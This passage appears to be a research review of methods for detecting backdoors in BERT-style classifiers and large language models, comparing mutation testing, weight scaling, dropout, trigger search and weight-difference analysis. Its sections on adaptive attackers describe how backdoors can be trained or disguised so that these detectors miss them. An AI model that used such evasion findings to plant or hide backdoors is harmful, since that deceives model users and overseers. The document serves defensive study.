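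The strength of a backdoor has affected how well other detectors work. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) examined methods that check whether a whole model has a backdoor. Backdoors were much harder for these methods to find when the attacker had trained the model on poisoned data either unusually aggressively or unusually cautiously. BDMMT works differently and checks single inputs, so it may not have this weakness. Wei and colleagues could have tested this by varying the training intensity.

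### Cases without a test

Every suspect model in the preprint had a backdoor, but BDMMT is meant for defenders who don't know whether their model has one, and most downloaded models presumably don't. A clean model has no backdoor triggers to detect, so only the method's false positive rate matters there. On AG News, that rate varied almost threefold between suspect models, so it is risky to assume that a clean model's rate would be near the lower end.

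The custom triggers also always included one at the same level as the attacker's. Wei and colleagues argue that this will hold in practice, because the system covers all the main levels. But attackers also use other kinds of trigger, such as punctuation or sentence structure. A simple way to test the system against an unfamiliar level would be to remove the custom word backdoor and then attack with word triggers.

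A defender who wants to cover all four levels has to run the style system alongside the other three models, and gets false alarms from both. On AG News, with a word backdoor in the suspect model, the two systems together would wrongly flag roughly 11 per cent of clean stories if their errors were independent. The preprint reports only separate tests of the two systems, on different versions of the dataset.

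None of the attackers in the experiments knew about BDMMT. A real attacker could read the paper, build a copy of the detector with the published operators and mutation rates, and try different triggers until one evaded detection. They could also leave the correct label on some triggered training texts, a technique that Rajabi and colleagues found could weaken detection of backdoored images.

Defenders can apply the BDMMT procedure to other language models, as Wei and colleagues say, because they can mutate any of them. But all the experiments used the same size of BERT, and even within this one model the best operator changed with the kind of trigger. There is therefore little reason to expect the same operators and rates to suit another model.

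### No independent test so far

No other group appears to have published a test of BDMMT. Zhou and colleagues describe it in their 2025 survey but don't test it. *BeDKD* (2025), a method for removing backdoors from text classifiers, would have been a natural place for a comparison because its experiments use BERT, include SST-2 and AG News, and cover a style attack. Those experiments compare BeDKD with ordinary fine-tuning, ONION and three other defences, but not with BDMMT.

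Later detectors of backdoor samples tend to require less access to the model. Peng and colleagues compared NETE with other methods that need neither the model's weights nor extra training, a criterion that excludes BDMMT. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* lists ONION and two newer methods, BBCaL and Chain-of-Scrutiny, as the methods most closely related to its own. BBCaL checks how consistent the predictions remain as it alters the text. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model for its reasoning and checks whether that reasoning supports the answer. Both newer methods can work through an online service, where a defender could not make mutants of the model.

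## 2024 to 2026: other weight changes, and models that write text

BDMMT changes neurons at random and uses 100 mutants of each retrained model. Other researchers have since chosen weight changes deliberately, and one image detector uses only five altered models. Much of this work concerns images, or tests whether a whole model has a backdoor instead of checking each input, so its implications for BERT are partly inferred.

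### Scaling up the last layers

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all of a picture's pixel values by several factors, such as 3, 5 and 7, and measures how many of the brighter versions keep the original label. Backdoor samples keep it more often than clean ones. But pixel values have a maximum, so bright areas soon turn white and can hide a white trigger. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies the model's weights, which have no maximum.

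They chose the weights in batch-normalisation layers, which most image networks contain. Such a layer standardises each number *a* with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then stretches and shifts the result by two learned weights, γ and β:

$$b = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying γ and β by 1.5 makes *b* 1.5 times as large, and the growth builds up over successive layers. The detector has four steps:

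1. Starting from the last batch-normalisation layer and working backwards, scale one more layer at a time until the altered model misclassifies more than 60 per cent of a set of clean samples. Call the number of scaled layers *k*.
2. Make five altered models, with the last *k*, *k* + 1, *k* + 2, *k* + 3 and *k* + 4 layers scaled.
3. Note which class the original model gives the input, and average the five altered models' probabilities for that class.
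4. Flag the input if the average is above 0.9.

Wang and colleagues discarded any mutant that lost more than a tenth of its accuracy. Hou and colleagues instead looked for models that get most clean images wrong, because changes that make a model misclassify clean images should leave its predictions on backdoor samples the same. Hou and colleagues' rule also removes a difficulty in Jin and colleagues' work, because the defender can set the strength of the change with 100 labelled clean images and no backdoor samples.

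They tested seven attacks on ResNet-18, a network with 20 batch-normalisation layers. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.992 on CIFAR-10, 0.969 on traffic signs and 0.990 on 200 classes from ImageNet. Checking each input takes six runs of the network, compared with 303 for BDMMT. Scaling all 20 layers detected almost nothing in three of eleven attacks, and scaling by factors below 1 brought the F1 score close to zero.

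### Why scaling should expose a backdoor

Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough scaling sends every input to the target class. They treat the internal features of each class as normally distributed, and show that a small trigger can move inputs from every other class into the target class only if the target class has the widest distribution. A point far from the centres of all the distributions most probably belongs to the widest one. Scaling pushes features outward, so clean inputs eventually join the backdoor samples in the target class.

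In an example with invented values, a single feature has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 for cats, and a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2 for the target class. The target class is more probable when the feature is below about 1.2 or above about 12.2. A typical cat, with a value of 4, is therefore classified as the target class once scaling roughly triples that value.

The proof assumes that the trigger is tiny, so its effect on the features is nearly linear. That is reasonable for a patch of a few pixels but doubtful for a text rewritten in another style. The proof also implies that scaling any one layer far enough will work, but the experiments contradict this. When Hou and colleagues scaled only the first layer by a factor of 100,000 against the Adaptive-Patch attack, just 0.44 per cent of clean images moved to the target class. They therefore scale many layers slightly,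 which works much better, although the theorem covers scaling only one layer.

### False alarms in the target class

If scaling pushes clean images toward the target class, clean images that already belong to that class may not change label. Hou and colleagues measured false positives separately for these images, which the BDMMT preprint does not do. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results as percentages.

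| Attack | Trigger | Clean images in the target class | Clean images in other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.20 | 1.88 |
| BATT | Rotation | 0.87 | 6.90 |
| ISSBA | Noise specific to each image | 17.22 | 0.61 |
| Blend | Faint overlay | 18.34 | 2.64 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 69.20 | 8.16 |

They conclude that the method separates clean from backdoor samples regardless of class. This holds for the patch and the rotation, but with WaNet the detector wrongly flags about seven in ten clean images of the target class, and roughly 14 per cent of all clean images in a ten-class task. With its error rates for the target class and the other classes unchanged, it would wrongly flag 39 per cent of clean samples in a balanced two-class task, such as sentiment analysis.

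Hou and colleagues also tested the detector on models without a backdoor, another test that the BDMMT preprint doesn't include. Across five clean models per dataset, the detector wrongly flagged 2.1 to 3.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, 6.1 to 7.0 per cent of traffic signs and at most 0.4 per cent of ImageNet images. They attribute the higher rate on traffic signs to overfitting, which keeps the model confident about some clean images even after scaling.

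### An attacker who trains against the detector

An attacker who knows the method can train the model to classify clean images correctly even after scaling. Hou and colleagues tried this with three triggers and four weightings of the extra training goal. The area under the curve stayed above 0.93 in 11 of the 12 cases and fell to 0.819 in the other.

The rule for choosing layers explains much of this resistance. It selected the last 10 layers in an ordinary backdoored model and the last 15 in one trained to evade detection, so it reached layers that the attacker had not prepared. The extra training also lowered accuracy on clean images to between 77.5 and 90.6 per cent, from about 94 per cent for an ordinary clean model. An attacker who trained against many depths at once would be a harder test, because few layers would be left unprepared.

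### Dropout and the choice of its strength

PSBD, the method in which Li and colleagues use dropout to find poisoned training images, gives each image *x* the score

$$PSU(x) = p_c(x) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_c^{(i)}(x)$$

where *c* is the class the model predicts without dropout, *p*<sub>c</sub> its probability, and *p*<sub>c</sub><sup>(i)</sup> its probability in the *i*-th run with dropout. This resembles BDMMT's prediction change, but the formula names the class and keeps the direction of the change. A low score is suspicious. Comparing with the undisturbed model turned out to be important. When Li and colleagues measured only how much repeated dropout runs differed from one another, WaNet's backdoor samples sometimes varied as much as clean ones.

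The defender needs clean images equal in number to 5 per cent of the training set, but they don't have to be labelled. She looks for a dropout rate at which about 80 per cent of predictions on these images change class, while predictions on the suspect training set change much less often. This gap suggests that the training set contains poisoned images, whose predictions are stable. She then flags every training image that scores below the 25th percentile of the clean images' scores.

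Averaged over seven attacks per dataset, PSBD detected 99.4 per cent of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 95.5 per cent on traffic signs and 92.9 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. It wrongly flagged 13.6, 19.2 and 12.1 per cent of clean images, respectively. A defender cleaning a training set may be able to discard that many clean images, but a service could hardly reject so many ordinary inputs. Against the simple patch on CIFAR-10, a rival method called SCAN detected every poisoned image with 0.9 per cent false positives, compared with 10.4 per cent for PSBD. But SCAN detected no images poisoned by Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to evade detectors, while PSBD detected 98.2 per cent.

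The Adaptive-Blend and WaNet attacks both leave the correct label on some triggered training images. This technique defeated Rajabi and colleagues' detector for one trigger, but PSBD still performed fairly well against it. PSBD's lowest detection rate was 89.9 per cent, for Adaptive-Blend on traffic signs. Halving the share of poisoned images, usually from 10 to 5 per cent, lowered PSBD's performance slightly in some settings.

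### What BERT would need

Hou and colleagues tested convolutional image networks, and Li and colleagues leave text to future work, so what follows is reasoning from BERT's design.

BERT uses layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation, which also has weights γ and β that a defender could scale. In a trained image network, batch normalisation uses a fixed mean and standard deviation stored during training, so enlarged features stay large. Layer normalisation computes both values from each token's 768 numbers, so the next such layer removes most of the growth. The theorem requires features that can become arbitrarily large, so its condition would not be met. Scaling the last normalisation layer would not help either, because it would multiply all the class scores by about the same factor, making the model more confident without changing its label.

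A defender could try scaling the linear units between the normalisation layers. Each encoder layer adds the outputs of these units to its own input, so scaling them would change the balance between the two. It is an open question whether this would change the model's predictions less on backdoor samples than on clean ones.

Dropout is easier to apply, since BERT already contains dropout layers that users normally switch off after training. Devlin and colleagues trained it with a dropout rate of 10 per cent, so it tolerates some missing values, and its predictions on clean text would probably change only at a higher rate. Someone who downloads a model would also have to choose that rate without access to the suspect training set.

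Both methods have a problem with two-class tasks. Hou and colleagues increase the damage until the model misclassifies 60 per cent of clean samples, and Li and colleagues until 80 per cent have changed class. In a balanced two-class task, a model that puts everything in one class is still right half the time, so the model may never reach either limit. A sentiment classifier would need lower limits, and its clean target-class texts would still look stable.

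### Searching for the most revealing change

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses optimisation to find a weight change that exposes a backdoor. It tests the whole model before anyone uses it, and focuses on backdoors triggered by style, sentence structure or machine-written text, where triggered inputs share no fixed words.

Suppose the suspect model labels comments as harmless or toxic. The defender collects texts that it confidently labels harmless, then adjusts its attention weights until it labels a few of them toxic. She runs the remaining texts through the altered model and records the difference between the two class scores for each. In a backdoored model, the adjustment tends to activate the neurons that normally respond to the trigger, and these push almost any text toward the target class, so the differences are similar across texts. In a clean model, the adjustment should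 carry over less well to texts it was not fitted to. CLIBE uses entropy to measure how similar the differences are and reports a backdoor if the entropy is low enough.

The defender repeats this for every ordered pair of classes, so a sentiment classifier takes two searches and AG News takes 12. She needs much less than BDMMT requires, with no training data from the task, because she can take the texts from a general collection such as Wikipedia articles or have ChatGPT write them.

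Zeng and colleagues report an average F1 score above 0.90 and an average area under the curve above 0.95 across three attacks, two types of transformer and four tasks. They say none of their three adaptive attacks, one aimed at the entropy measure and two at the search for the weight change, effectively evaded detection. They also scanned 49 popular models from the site Hugging Face. One appeared to contain a backdoor, and they sent the site their evidence.

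These scores are for whole models, so they are not comparable with BDMMT's rates for single texts. But a user could run CLIBE first. If it finds a backdoor, she can choose another model. If it finds nothing, she might decide that 303 extra classifications per text are not worth running. A run-time detector is then mainly useful when she has no good alternative to the suspect model, or when she is worried about a kind of trigger that CLIBE misses. CLIBE does not mainly target triggers that are fixed words or sentences, though Zeng and colleagues say it can incorporate existing methods for finding them.

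Zeng and colleagues argue that a style backdoor needs more neurons than one triggered by fixed words, because the model has to recognise something more abstract. If so, random mutations would affect a style backdoor more often. This may be one reason BDMMT detected styles less reliably than words, although neither group tested this explanation.

### A second backdoor as a probe

In BackFlush, Rachapudi and colleagues use the lower starting loss on a new backdoor to test whether a language model already contains one. The defender invents a trigger and an output, then measures the loss on this new pair in both the suspect model and a clean baseline, before training either on it. She reports a backdoor if

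$$L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{suspect}} > \tau$$

where τ is a threshold. For a classifier, a clean model might give the new target class a probability of 0.02 on triggered texts, a loss of 3.9, and the suspect model 0.10, a loss of 2.3. The gap of 1.6 would count as evidence of a backdoor if τ were 1. (These numbers are invented.)

BDMMT needs a stronger similarity between backdoors, because a new backdoor could be easy to learn but respond to mutation differently from the attacker's. A lower starting loss also has a simpler explanation. Many of the harmful outputs that Rachapudi and colleagues list are insults aimed at ethnic or religious groups. Training a model to write some insults may raise the probability it gives to others, whatever the trigger. Its loss on a new insult would then start lower even if the two backdoors shared no mechanism.

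The comparison could still be useful to someone running BDMMT. Before retraining, she could add her custom trigger to clean texts and measure how far the suspect model's output shifts toward the target class. A larger shift than in a clean BERT classifier would suggest that the attacker's backdoor responds to her trigger. But she would need a clean classifier for the same task, and if she had a good one, she could use it instead of the suspect model.

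Rachapudi and colleagues also remove backdoors by training the model on new, harmless associations and then making it unlearn them. They report that this lowers the attack success rate to about 1 per cent. BDMMT does only the first step, so this result does not show that its custom backdoor erases the attacker's.

### How hard the attacker trained

The experiments on training intensity in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on film-review sentences and hate speech. The attacks used a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger.

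| | Cautious | Ordinary | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of poisoned training data | 0.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| End of training | Attack success reaches 70% | Attack success reaches 70% | 200 passes through the data |

The study tried three detectors that test whole models. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger by following the gradient of the loss, and the third classifies models from statistics of their weights. Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Cautious and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than ordinary training did in 12 of the 18. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech data fell from 100 per cent to zero.

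The two kinds of training seem to defeat the searches in different ways. After aggressive training, the loss is almost flat around the true trigger, so the gradient gives little guidance toward it. After cautious training the gradient still leads there, but in one example the loss at the trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so the search would not recognise what it had found. (A loss of 5.0 is surprisingly high for a two-class backdoor that works on 70 per cent of texts, since each success contributes less than 0.7.)

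The study did not test mutation. Cautious training probably leaves backdoor samples with a smaller margin, which in the toy model makes them hard to tell from clean ones. BDMMT's retraining on clean text might weaken such a backdoor further. Aggressive training should give backdoor samples a larger margin and make them more stable. But 200 passes through the data would probably make the model very confident about clean texts too, which could raise the number of false alarms.

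Image experiments give some reason to doubt the first prediction. When Hou and colleagues reduced the share of poisoned images to 0.5 per cent, the area under the curve was still 0.913 or higher for all three triggers, although one of the attacks then worked only 3.9 per cent of the time. They changed only the amount of poison, not the learning rate or when training stopped.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

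Mutation methods involve changing a model's weights and observing what it does. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The defender needs that model's weights, the public base model it came from, and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base.

Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's shows what fine-tuning changed. For each token *v* in the vocabulary, Khilar computes a score *s*<sub>v</sub> for how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. These raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with the same token's scores in the clean models:

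$$z_v = \frac{s_v - \text{clean mean of } s_v}{\text{clean standard deviation of } s_v}$$

In one test, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a question-answering model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. For each of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top candidate was part of the trigger.

Khilar also tried to defeat the method. It still found 12 of 14 triggers when the attacker left the early layers unchanged during poisoning. It found none in 16 models when the attacker left more layers unchanged during poisoning than the method reads, then added misleading changes to them. In eight of these models the added changes were random noise of a plausible size, and the backdoor still worked every time. The method also failed when the attacker added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty,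 which did not reduce attack success or clean accuracy. Khilar does not claim to have fixed either failure.

This approach might suit BERT, whose original weights are public. Khilar describes an earlier method that compared BERT's word embeddings with those of the original model. Trigger words scored 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1. Such a check would cover the embeddings, which BDMMT never mutates. It would do little against a style trigger, which doesn't rely on a particular word. Khilar's own method works least well on common words.

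One of Khilar's experiments may also help explain why backdoors resist mutation. Restoring all the early-layer weights that the method reads to their original values left the attack success rate at 97 per cent. In a 32-layer model, no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor, though the first eight together were. A backdoor with that much redundancy would be hard to break with random changes, even if none of its neurons were especially strong.

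### Models that write text

A classifier gives each input one list of class probabilities, and BDMMT compares the original model's list with its mutants' lists. A model that writes text produces a new list for every token, with probabilities for tens of thousands of possible tokens. Each list depends on the text already written, so if a mutant chooses a different first word, its later lists are for a different sentence and can't be compared with the original model's.

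A defender could avoid this by giving every mutant the original model's answer and asking how probable it finds each token. For an answer with tokens *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>T</sub>, a model *m* and a mutant *m′*, the average change would be

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\log p_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{m'}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right|$$

where *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for the tokens before *y*<sub>t</sub>. This is a possible adaptation, not a published detector, and it has obvious weaknesses. In Khilar's example, the clean answer is "The answer is Lima" and the backdoored one "The answer is Quito". Only the last word shows the backdoor, and averaging would dilute it. The correct answer may also be just as stable under mutation, because the model is sure of it. Famous quotations and standard refusals would raise false alarms for the same reason.

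The task becomes more like classification if the defender knows what kind of harm to expect. Zeng and colleagues extended CLIBE to text generators, such as GPT-Neo-1.3B, that they had modified to produce toxic text. The defender can then test any answer for toxicity. A backdoor that inserts a subtle error into computer code would need a different test, which the defender would have to think of in advance.

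The other obstacle is the storage and computation required. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes, so 300 complete mutants would take 4.8 terabytes. Storing only lists of the changed neurons would avoid most of that, as it would for BERT, but would not reduce the computation. An 8-billion-weight model has about 73 times as many weights as the smaller BERT, and the computation needed to process a text grows roughly in proportion. Running one prompt through 303 versions would therefore take about as much computation as 22,000 BERT classifications, not counting the computation needed to generate the answer. The defender would also have to train the custom backdoors into a model of that size.

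A method that needed only five altered models, like Hou and colleagues' detector, would reduce this to six passes. But many large language models use normalisation that recomputes its scale for each token, so they would pose the same difficulty as BERT. Checking the whole model once avoids the extra passes for each prompt, but model size can still be a problem. Khilar tested models of at most about half a billion weights, and cites work on detecting poisoned add-on weights in which the area under the curve fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for those with 7 billion.
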